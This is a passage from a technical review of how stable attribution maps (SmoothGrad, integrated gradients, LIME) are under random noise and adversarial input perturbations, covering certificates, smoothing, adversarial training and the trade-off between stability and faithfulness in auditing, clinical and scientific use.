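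Another limitation is that the bounds hold only for an average over infinitely many copies. With $n$ copies, the map's random error can reach about $M/\sqrt{n}$. Two maps of the same image from 50 separate draws each can therefore differ by $0.2M$, as much as the bound allows for a perturbation of $0.25\sigma$. Reusing the same noise for both images removes that difference, but an attacker who knows the noise can then target a fixed, finite average. The theorem does not cover this average, which in a ReLU network still jumps whenever one copy crosses a border.

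Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues show that the number of copies SmoothGrad needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while their bound for C-LIME grows slightly faster than the number of features. Their experiments used random noise and recorded the largest change in the explanation over ten Gaussian neighbours of each input. On data with 2 to 15 features, this change levelled off near zero for SmoothGrad with about 200 copies, and somewhat higher for C-LIME.

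### Smoothed maps under attack

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, attacked smoothed and unsmoothed attribution maps on CIFAR-10. They smooth a map by averaging it over noise drawn uniformly from an $\ell_2$ ball instead of Gaussian noise, and the attack targets the smoothed map directly. Each cell gives the top-1000 intersection, followed by Kendall's rank correlation.

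| Explainer | Ordinary training | TRADES | IG-NORM | IGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.34, 0.15 | 0.65, 0.46 | 0.66, 0.47 | 0.84, 0.76 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.39, 0.17 | 0.61, 0.41 | 0.63, 0.42 | 0.84, 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47, 0.17 | 0.68, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.51 | 0.84, 0.78 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.53, 0.38 | 0.65, 0.45 | 0.67, 0.45 | 0.85, 0.76 |

The other three columns are for networks with special training. TRADES protects the predicted label, while IG-NORM and IGR protect the explanation.

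A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the top-1,000 overlap between two unrelated maps would be about 0.33. On the ordinary network, the attack reduced the simple gradient's overlap to this chance level, and smoothing raised it only slightly. The clearest gain was in the rank correlation of integrated gradients, which more than doubled. On the TRADES and IG-NORM networks, smoothing made all eight scores slightly worse.

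The smoothing was weak because the ball had a radius of 0.5, which gave the noise a standard deviation of about 0.009 per input value, less than a tenth of what Yeh and colleagues used. The choice of measure also matters, as Wang and Kong point out, because the theorem of Yeh and colleagues limits how far an explanation moves, not how much its features are reordered. Averaging can shrink the gaps between the features' scores, so that even a small change in the explanation reorders the features.

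### A certificate for the top features

A failed attack doesn't show that a better one would also fail. For a modified SmoothGrad, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) prove in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* a lower bound on the top-k intersection that holds for every perturbation within an $\ell_2$ budget $\rho$.

*Sparsified SmoothGrad* computes a gradient map for each noisy copy of the input, then sets the pixels with the largest absolute gradients (for example, the top tenth) to 1 and all others to 0. It averages these maps, so a pixel's smoothed score $p_i$ is the share of noisy copies in which that pixel was set to 1.

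The proof begins with how far an attacker can lower one such share. Of all the sets of copies that make up a share $p_i$ of the cloud, the one that loses most when the centre moves by $\rho$ is a half-space perpendicular to the move. The share of the cloud in that half-space falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_i) - \rho/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. By the same argument, the attacker can raise another pixel's share $p_j$ to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_j) + \rho/\sigma)$. Pixel $i$ therefore stays at least level with pixel $j$ for every perturbation up to the length

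$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_i) - \Phi^{-1}(p_j)\big).$$

With shares of 0.9 and 0.5 and $\sigma = 0.2$, this radius is $0.1 \times (1.28 - 0) = 0.128$.

Comparing the pixel ranked $i$ with the one ranked $2K - i$ is enough to certify that at least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels stay in the top $K$. For example, when $K = 4$ and $i = 3$, the comparison is between the third pixel and the fifth. If their shares are 0.9 and 0.5, the first three pixels all stay at or above every pixel ranked fifth or lower within a radius of 0.128. At least three of the original four must then remain in the top four. If fewer did, at least two pixels from rank five or below would have entered, and, ties aside, the first three would still rank above them, which would put at least five pixels in the top four.

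Computing the shares from a finite number of copies weakens the certificate. For all 150,528 numbers of an ImageNet image at once, with 95 per cent confidence, the error in each share is at most

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \times 150{,}528 / 0.05)}{2q}}$$

for $q$ copies. SmoothGrad's usual 50 copies give $c = 0.395$, which could turn the true shares behind 0.9 and 0.5 into 0.505 and 0.895, so nothing is certain. With 8,192 copies, $c$ is 0.031. The shares are then at worst 0.869 and 0.531, and the radius shrinks from 0.128 to 0.104. This guarantee compares the sampled map of the original image with the exact smoothed map of the perturbed one, so comparing two sampled maps would add further error.

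Levine and colleagues also give a simpler rule for a single pixel. A pixel that is in the top tenth in at least half of the copies has a share of at least 0.5. Only so many other pixels can have comparable shares, because all the shares add up to a tenth of the number of pixels. With $\sigma = 0.2$, a budget of 0.03 and 8,192 copies, the rule guarantees that such a pixel stays in about the top 31 per cent.

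The certified perturbations are very small. Levine and colleagues certify ImageNet images against perturbations of length 0.03, enough to change about 58 of an image's 150,528 values by one brightness level each. The attack by Ghorbani and colleagues uses perturbations about 400 times as long, so a certificate at 0.03 does not rule out a successful attack at 12.

An explainer with a weak certificate can still resist attacks. For Quadratic SmoothGrad, which averages squared gradients, the largest certified overlap on ImageNet was only 0.00023. But when Levine and colleagues attacked the maps on CIFAR-10, Quadratic SmoothGrad held up about as well as a slightly relaxed version of their own method, and both did better than ordinary SmoothGrad. Their method gets a stronger certificate because it scores each pixel 1 or 0, which produces large gaps between the pixels' average scores, and the proof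 depends on those gaps.

Levine and colleagues contrast their certificate with an earlier one by Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which needs no smoothing. The earlier certificate measures how far an input lies from the edge of its linear region in a ReLU network. The gradient can't change within that distance, but the method requires a piecewise linear network.

### A guarantee on the direction of the map

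Wang and Kong use their uniform smoothing to seek a lower limit on the cosine similarity between the original and the perturbed map, which is 1 if both point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. As before, only the unshared copies can make a difference. If $V_S$ is the volume of one ball of copies and $V_U$ the volume that belongs to only one of the two balls, the smoothed map $h(x)$ moves by at most $a = M V_U/V_S$. With $c$ now the length of $h(x)$, their theorem puts the cosine similarity at no less than

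$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2 + a^2}}.$$

The published formula gives the similarity after a movement perpendicular to the original map, but a movement that also points slightly backwards turns the map further. The correct lower limit is $\sqrt{1 - a^2/c^2}$ if $a$ is smaller than $c$, and there is no useful limit otherwise. At $a = 0.75c$ the published formula gives 0.80 and the correct one gives 0.66. At $a = c$ they give 0.71 and 0, so a published value of 0.71 or less guarantees nothing. All the lower limits that Wang and Kong report for fixed budgets are below 0.71, ranging from 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet.

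The correction also limits the perturbation budget. The smoothed map is an average of maps whose length is at most $M$, so $c$ can't exceed $M$, and $a$ is smaller than $c$ only if the two balls overlap by more than half. On MNIST with a smoothing radius of 3.5, that requires a perturbation shorter than about 0.17. Wang and Kong report a guaranteed similarity of 0.9 for perturbations of up to 0.40. The similarity never fell below the stated limits on their 200,000 attacked images, but this shows only that the search found no counterexample.

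The theorem was meant to replace the upper bound on the worst-case deviation that Wang and Kong published in 2023. That bound applies to attributions without smoothing, but it assumes a locally linear network and requires the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which take too much computation for large images. Uniform smoothing avoids both requirements and, with the corrected formula, still gives a valid guarantee for short perturbations. Wang and Kong also tried *center smoothing*, a general method for certifying structured outputs. Its upper limit on 1 minus the cosine similarity was above 1 for every perturbation budget they tested, so it could not rule out perpendicular maps.

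More recent guarantees, such as those of Jin and colleagues, often concern properties other than how far an attribution moves.

### Penalising curvature

Smoothing leaves the model unchanged, whereas training can produce a model whose gradient changes more slowly with the input. The most direct way to do this is to add a penalty on the Hessian to the training loss. Yeh and colleagues show that reducing curvature also lowers the upper bound on the gradient's infidelity, because the gradient describes a linear model exactly.

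Which test improves depends on the penalty. In the earlier example of a Hessian with one singular value of 10 and 9,999 of 1, lowering the 10 to 1 almost eliminates the attacker's advantage but hardly affects the random result. A penalty on the Frobenius norm can do the reverse. If it shrinks the 9,999 small values from 1 to 0.1 and leaves the 10 unchanged, the norm falls from 100.5 to 14.1. The random result improves by 86 per cent and the adversarial result doesn't change. A penalty that drives the Frobenius norm close to zero must eventually improve both results, since the largest singular value can't exceed that norm.

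Yeh and colleagues propose adversarial training as a substitute for a direct Hessian penalty. They consider the penalty computationally intensive because each training step would have to differentiate the Hessian.

### Adversarial training

Let $\ell$ be the classification loss, which ordinary adversarial training keeps low on perturbed images. For a classifier with two classes, Yeh and colleagues prove that

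$$\mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta) \le \mathbb{E}\,\ell(x) + \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(x)\|_* + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\|\nabla^2 f(x+\delta)\|,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ measures the largest first-order change in the score per unit of budget. They infer that minimising the left-hand side in effect penalises large gradients and large curvature. But the inequality runs the wrong way for that conclusion, since a small left-hand side doesn't force the right-hand side to be small. If the score of the correct class swings between 20 and 30 within the budget, the loss stays below three in a billion, while the gradient can turn sharply.

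Whether adversarial training stabilises explanations therefore has to be tested. On MNIST, Yeh and colleagues found that it lowered the largest change over 50 random draws from 2.32 to 0.21 for the simple gradient times input, and from 2.05 to 0.16 for integrated gradients. These figures come from the appendix table, which scales explanations differently from the main table, so part of the fall may reflect shorter gradients rather than steadier ones. The fall for SHAP was smaller, from 0.35 to 0.23, but it is easier to interpret because the SHAP figure for the ordinary network matches the one in the main table, where every explanation has length 1.

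Levine and colleagues used a directed attack on MNIST and found almost no benefit from adversarial training. After the attack, the overlap among the top quarter of pixels was 57.3 per cent on an ordinary network and 58.5 per cent on an adversarially trained one. The two MNIST results suggest that training a network to protect its label can make its explanations more stable under random perturbations without protecting them from an attacker, although the experiments also differed in their networks, budgets and distance measures.

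In Wang and Kong's CIFAR-10 experiments, TRADES raised the simple gradient's top-1000 intersection under attack from 0.34 to 0.65. TRADES trains on images perturbed to change the label and penalises changes in the class probabilities, but it never uses the explanation during training. Huang and colleagues also found better worst-case correlations after adversarial training. Levine's near-zero gain is therefore not a general rule, and a tester has to attack the explanations of the particular network.

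Training on the explanation itself has a more consistent effect under attack. For each training image, Levine and colleagues search for a perturbed copy $\tilde{x}$ that damages the gradient map, and add the penalty $\lambda\|\phi(x) - \phi(\tilde{x})\|_2^2$ to the classification loss. This raised the overlap on MNIST above 80 per cent and reduced accuracy only slightly. IGR, which extends TRADES with a penalty on the angle between the two maps, reached 0.84 on CIFAR-10. IG-NORM, which penalises the largest integrated gradients between an image and its perturbed copy, did barely better than TRADES.

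Levine and colleagues used the same kind of attack in training and in testing, so the network may have learned to resist that kind in particular. Neither their penalty nor IGR comes with a certificate.

### Which test each remedy improves

| Remedy | Random-noise test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing the gradient | Large gain on MNIST, none on CIFAR-10 | Small gain on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network |
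| Penalty on the largest singular value of the Hessian | May hardly change | Improves |
| Penalty on the Frobenius norm of the Hessian | Improves | May not change unless the norm becomes very small |
| Adversarial training on labels | Improves on MNIST | Almost no gain on MNIST, large gain on CIFAR-10 |
| Training on the explanation | Not reported by Levine or by Wang and Kong | Large gain on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |

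Changing the explainer can also help on one or both tests. Fixing LIME's segments on CIFAR-10 helped only against accidental failures. Entropy-regularised integrated gradients did better than closely related methods on both tests.

A certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, including random ones, but ordinary noise on a large image is usually longer than that radius. Rounding an ImageNet photograph to 256 brightness levels produces an error with an $\ell_2$ length of about 0.44, more than three times the 0.128 radius in the example. The certificate therefore rules out very short attacks, but only a random-noise test can show how far the rounding error in an ordinary image file typically moves the map.

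## What an unstable explanation says about the explainer

In both tests, a large change in the explanation usually counts against the explainer. But the change may accurately reflect a change in the model's behaviour, so a stability score alone can't distinguish a faulty explainer from an accurate explainer of an erratic model.

### A gradient map can be correct at both inputs

Ghorbani and colleagues note that their attack changes the input, and that the new map correctly measures the network's gradient at the changed input. They conclude that the maps are vulnerable but the method isn't broken, and they attribute the difference between the maps to the network.

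For example, in the earlier model with two neurons, the first 5,000 features have the higher gradients before the attack, and the other 5,000 do afterwards. Anyone can confirm both facts by differentiating the model.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the answer depends on what the explanation is for. They imagine an image classifier that relies on both the object and background noise, with different parts of the background mattering in different images. Someone debugging the classifier needs to see those background pixels, because relying on them is the flaw. Someone who wants to understand the objects needs an explanation limited to what the model uses consistently for similar inputs, and that explanation may have to be more robust than the model. The defence by Ghorbani and colleagues therefore works for the person debugging the classifier, but not for the person who wants to understand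 the objects, because the explanation accurately describes the model's reliance on the background as well.

### How little an unchanged label guarantees

Most attacks require only that the model's predicted label stays the same. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, object that this barely constrains the model, since a two-class model that guessed at random would keep its label half the time.

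Ju and colleagues showed that a model can change its reasoning without changing its label by training one whose reasoning is partly visible. An extractor picks about 20 per cent of the words in a sentence from a film review, and a classifier sees only those words. They then searched for word replacements that kept the meaning and the predicted sentiment but changed the extractor's choice. With 10 per cent of the words replaced, 31.8 per cent of the sentences had a version in which the extractor chose none of the words it had originally chosen or their synonyms. With 20 per cent replaced, 50.5 per cent did. The experiment involves no explainer, so the change must lie in the model.

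It relies on a model that discards four fifths of each sentence, and an ordinary classifier may not switch so completely. It also uses a directed search, so it doesn't show how often random changes have the same effect.

A stricter condition on the output removes only some of the doubt. In the target-map attacks of Dombrowski and colleagues, the network's outputs hardly changed, but its gradient still changed direction.

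### Checking a disputed pair of maps

A user can often settle the matter for a given pair of inputs by checking what each map predicts. Let $I$ be a change to the input, such as blanking out one region, and let $\Delta f(x) = f(x) - f(x - I)$ be the fall in the model's score. An attribution that gives scores per unit of input predicts a fall of $I^\top\phi(x)$, so its error is $e(x) = I^\top\phi(x) - \Delta f(x)$. For an original input $x$ and a perturbed input $x'$, the triangle inequality gives

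$$|e(x)| + |e(x')| \ge |I^\top\phi(x) - I^\top\phi(x')| - |\Delta f(x) - \Delta f(x')|.$$

Suppose blanking out a region lowers the model's score by 0.30 in the original image and 0.31 in the perturbed one, while the explanation maps for the two images predict falls of 0.35 and 0.05. The predictions differ by 0.30 but the actual falls by only 0.01, so the maps' errors must add up to at least 0.29. Here the errors are 0.05 and 0.26, and the second map is the faulty one. If the actual falls had been 0.35 and 0.05, both maps would have been right and the model's behaviour would have changed. Yeh and colleagues prove a general result of this kind: if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, its infidelity must be large at some nearby input.

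Whether the gradient is accurate depends on the size of the change $I$. For an infinitesimal change, the gradient has no error at either input, which is the defence Ghorbani and colleagues offer. If $I$ removes a whole region, the gradient can be badly wrong. A clinician who reads the bright area as the reason for a diagnosis is thinking of something much closer to removal, so a mathematically correct gradient can still mislead them.

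Some instability clearly comes from the explainer. Fixing LIME's segments made it fail far less often on MNIST, although the model stayed the same. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers define the properties of explanations, describes another clear case, in which adding a constant to the input doesn't change the model's output.

For example, let $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$ and take the input (1, 3). Gradient times input gives the scores (2, 3), so the second feature ranks higher. Now add 10 to both features and have the model subtract 10 from each before computing $f$. The model's output and its gradient, (2, 1), stay the same, but gradient times input now gives (22, 13), so the explanation method, not the model, is responsible for the first feature now ranking higher.

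Usually the two contributions are harder to separate. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that a claim of stability means little unless the explainer is specified. They compared heat maps of chest X-rays from an early and a late stage of training, using only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. The figures give the overlap of the highlighted areas, where 1 means no change.

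| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network according to LayerCAM, a method related to Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM++ gives DenseNet201 as the most stable. The experiment changed the networks' weights, not their inputs, so it supports the same conclusion about input perturbations only by analogy. The analogy is a good one, though, because Ivankay and colleagues found that a single explainer under attack got very different scores on seven MNIST networks that differed only in their starting weights.

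### A new definition of similar inputs

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to take the model out of the measurement. They argue that two inputs can look alike and share a label although the model treats them differently, and that existing tests then charge the model's weakness to the explainer. They count $\tilde{x}$ as similar to $x$ only if

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho,$$

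where $F_y$ is the logit of the predicted class. Their metric, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average $\ell_2$ distance between the attribution of $x$ and those of similar inputs. As an average it belongs with the random-noise tests, although the inputs don't come from ordinary noise.

The perturbed images come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Kiourti and colleagues train a separate GAN for each image, on about 1,500 copies of it. Extra terms in the generator's loss are meant to keep the label unchanged and control the logit. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

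They tested eight explainers on a well-trained and a badly trained network for each of three data sets. The two CIFAR-10 networks, for example, were 83.9 and 56.9 per cent accurate. An existing sensitivity score, which compares an image with nearby training images, ranked the explainers differently on the two networks. Integrated gradients came last on the good CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the bad one, and SmoothGrad rose from second to first on MNIST. OSR gave the same ranking on both networks for every data set.

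The constant order doesn't show that OSR measures the explainer alone, although Kiourti and colleagues take it as evidence of this. An alphabetical ranking of the explainers would also be the same on both networks. If stability is a property of the model and explainer together, as Elangovan and Ting argue, a good metric should sometimes rank the explainers differently when the model changes. The comparison also includes no attack on explanations, so it can't show that OSR improves on the adversarial test.

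The definition also allows large changes in predicted probability. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately set $\delta$ high, at 5, so that the generated images can differ as much as the label permits. That nearly restores the same-label condition they meant to replace. With two classes and the other logit fixed, a drop of 5 in the predicted class's logit can lower its probability from 0.998 to 0.73. Even a small $\delta$ would allow large changes, because the definition ignores the other classes. If the predicted class's logit stays at 8 while the other class's rises from 2 to 7.9, the predicted class's probability falls from 0.998 to 0.52, and the two inputs still count as similar.

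The printed formula for the extra loss also has the condition backwards. It penalises logit gaps smaller than $\delta$ and ignores larger ones, so an exact copy of the image has a loss of 5, while an image whose logit has fallen by 7 has none. This may be a misprint, since the paper reports gaps of at most $\delta$.

The basic complaint is still sound, and applies to random noise as much as to attacks. Kiourti and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value to a CIFAR-10 image, and the network misclassified about half of the copies, rising to 85 per cent at 0.06. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.04, only about 25 of 1,000 copies kept their label. A random-noise test that included every copy would mostly compare explanations of different predictions. These rates come from one image and one network, and other models, such as the standard CelebA model of Huang and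 colleagues, change their predictions far less often.

A tester can meet the complaint without a generative network by adding ordinary noise to the input and keeping only the copies whose full set of class probabilities stays within a stated tolerance. If the noise has a single standard deviation, the copies all lie at nearly the same distance from the original and miss most of its neighbourhood, as Kiourti and colleagues object. Drawing noise at several standard deviations avoids this. An adversarial search can use the same tolerance as a constraint.

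### The explanation that never changes

Yeh and colleagues warn about a constant explainer, which might return a bright disc in the centre for every image. Such an explainer scores perfectly on both tests, because no attack can succeed against it and its certified radius is unlimited. Selecting explainers by stability alone therefore favours it.

A constant explanation can be exactly right, as the gradient of a linear model is. It is wrong when the model's behaviour varies, and we can detect this only by comparing the explanation with the model. Infidelity, which averages $e(x)^2$ over a chosen distribution of changes $I$, therefore naturally complements both tests.

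The choice of $I$ needs care. The table gives the infidelity of three explanations of the model $f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ at the input (3, 1), where each perturbation changes one feature.

| Explanation | Scores | Feature removed | Feature lowered by 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | (2, 2) | 5 | 0.62 |
| Gradient | (6, 2) | 41 | 0.004 |
| Average gradient from a baseline of zero | (3, 1) | 0 | 0.33 |

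The gradient is about 150 times better than the constant explanation when the test uses small changes, but the constant explanation wins when the test uses removal, and a careless tester could conclude that it is more faithful. A tester should use changes of the size that the map's reader has in mind, and should also report the score of a constant explanation as a baseline to show whether an explainer does better.

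Ju and colleagues raise a serious objection to all such checks. Changing features and recording the output is itself a way of attributing importance, so the check may only measure how closely an explainer resembles that method. They compared three explainers for text and could make any of them rank first by choosing whether the check deleted words, replaced them or padded them out. Yeh and colleagues provide much of the evidence themselves by proving that the gradient, occlusion and Shapley values each minimise infidelity for some choice of $I$. The objection rules out a universal ranking by faithfulness, but a tester can still measure how well a map predicts the effect of one specified kind of change, if the user cares about that change.

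Yeh and colleagues also checked the explanations by replacing the network's last layer with random weights. An explanation that depends on what the network learned should then change. For gradients and integrated gradients, with or without SmoothGrad, the rank correlation between the maps before and after was only 0.10 to 0.18. It was 0.57 to 0.62 when they ignored the signs of the scores, as many published saliency maps do. This check catches a constant explanation, which can't change, but an explainer that returned random scores would pass it, so it can't replace the infidelity measure.

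Stability and faithfulness can also diverge in less extreme cases. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable explainer but the least faithful, and they ask whether there is a trade-off. The result may be partly due to their faithfulness score, which tests how well the summed scores of some features track the fall in output when those features are removed. This favours explainers that multiply by the input, such as integrated gradients. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing these explainers separately from those that don't multiply by the input. When they did so, SmoothGrad usually improved stability and lowered infidelity.

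A small experiment by Yeh and colleagues gives some idea of how useful a stable explanation is when it isn't faithful. They trained one model to rely on a picture and another to rely on its caption, then asked 16 people to work out from the explanations which was which. People were right 47 per cent of the time with the simple gradient and 50 per cent with SmoothGrad, no better than guessing, but 88 per cent with an explanation designed to minimise infidelity. There were only 32 answers per explainer, and the designed explanation had an advantage because its design used the fact that the choice was between two halves of the image.

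### Someone with a reason to mislead

An auditor who examines a lender's decisions may face a party that wants the explanations to look harmless. If that party can alter the inputs, it will look for the change that helps it most, so the average effect of random noise is irrelevant. The auditor needs an adversarial test that allows changes as large as the party could make unnoticed. It hardly matters here whether the explainer or the network is at fault, because a misleading explanation damages the audit either way.

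The main weakness of this choice is that a lender who owns the model has better options than perturbing inputs. Ju and colleagues describe an attack from earlier work in which the owner trains a classifier to recognise the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP send to the model, then uses a different, harmless model to answer them. The explanations could be perfectly stable and pass both tests. Ju and colleagues reply that the attack fails if the auditor can inspect the model's structure. The adversarial test is therefore adequate against someone who controls only the inputs, but an auditor facing the model's owner also needs to inspect the model itself.

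### Noise in a clinic or a sensor

A hospital mainly needs to know how much explanations change under the disturbances that actually occur in its images, because noise in an X-ray detector is not adversarial. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration. They varied the radiation dose and rotated the image in synthetic mammograms, and compared each of two explainers' heat maps before and after these changes. The similarity between the before and after maps fluctuated noticeably, while the model's accuracy stayed stable.

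Some of these changes aren't small; one example rotates the image by 50 degrees. Accuracy over a set of images can also stay stable while individual predictions change. But the principle is right. Lago and colleagues treat consistency as only a first step, before checking whether explanations agree with known lesions, are faithful to the model and are useful to the clinician.

A hospital would do better to estimate how often the explanation map moves past a harmful threshold than to measure the worst case, although patient safety seems to call for the worst case rather than the average. The worst perturbation may be one that no scanner would produce, and Subhash and colleagues add that a few isolated points can determine a maximum even if the explanation is smooth everywhere else. If anyone could tamper with the images, the hospital would need the adversarial test as well.

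It may be hard to learn what manufacturers tested from their public documents. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) reviewed 519 FDA summaries of medical devices that use AI and found sparse reporting on trustworthiness. No summary gave evidence on all six qualities the review looked for, which include robustness and explainability.

### A scientist reading one map

A scientist who studies a single map wants to know what the model uses, and perhaps what that reveals about nature, so faithfulness comes first. Subhash and colleagues recommend maximising robustness only within a limit on how much faithfulness is lost. Their example is a researcher looking for protein interactions, who can weed out false leads but can't recover a real one that is missing from the explanation. For that researcher, smoothing away an unstable detail could be a worse mistake than keeping it.

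A random-noise test is still useful here for judging individual features. A region that stays among the most important in nearly all slightly altered copies is a better candidate for a real regularity than one that ranks highly in only one copy. The adversarial test is also relevant, even though natural inputs aren't chosen to mislead. A successful attack shows that the model can reach the same answer with a very different gradient a tiny distance away, which gives a scientist reason to hesitate before treating the map as a discovery about proteins. The scientist can still use the map as a description of the model at that input. A claim about proteins needs more evidence, starting with whether the same features matter in similar real examples, in retrained models and under another explainer.
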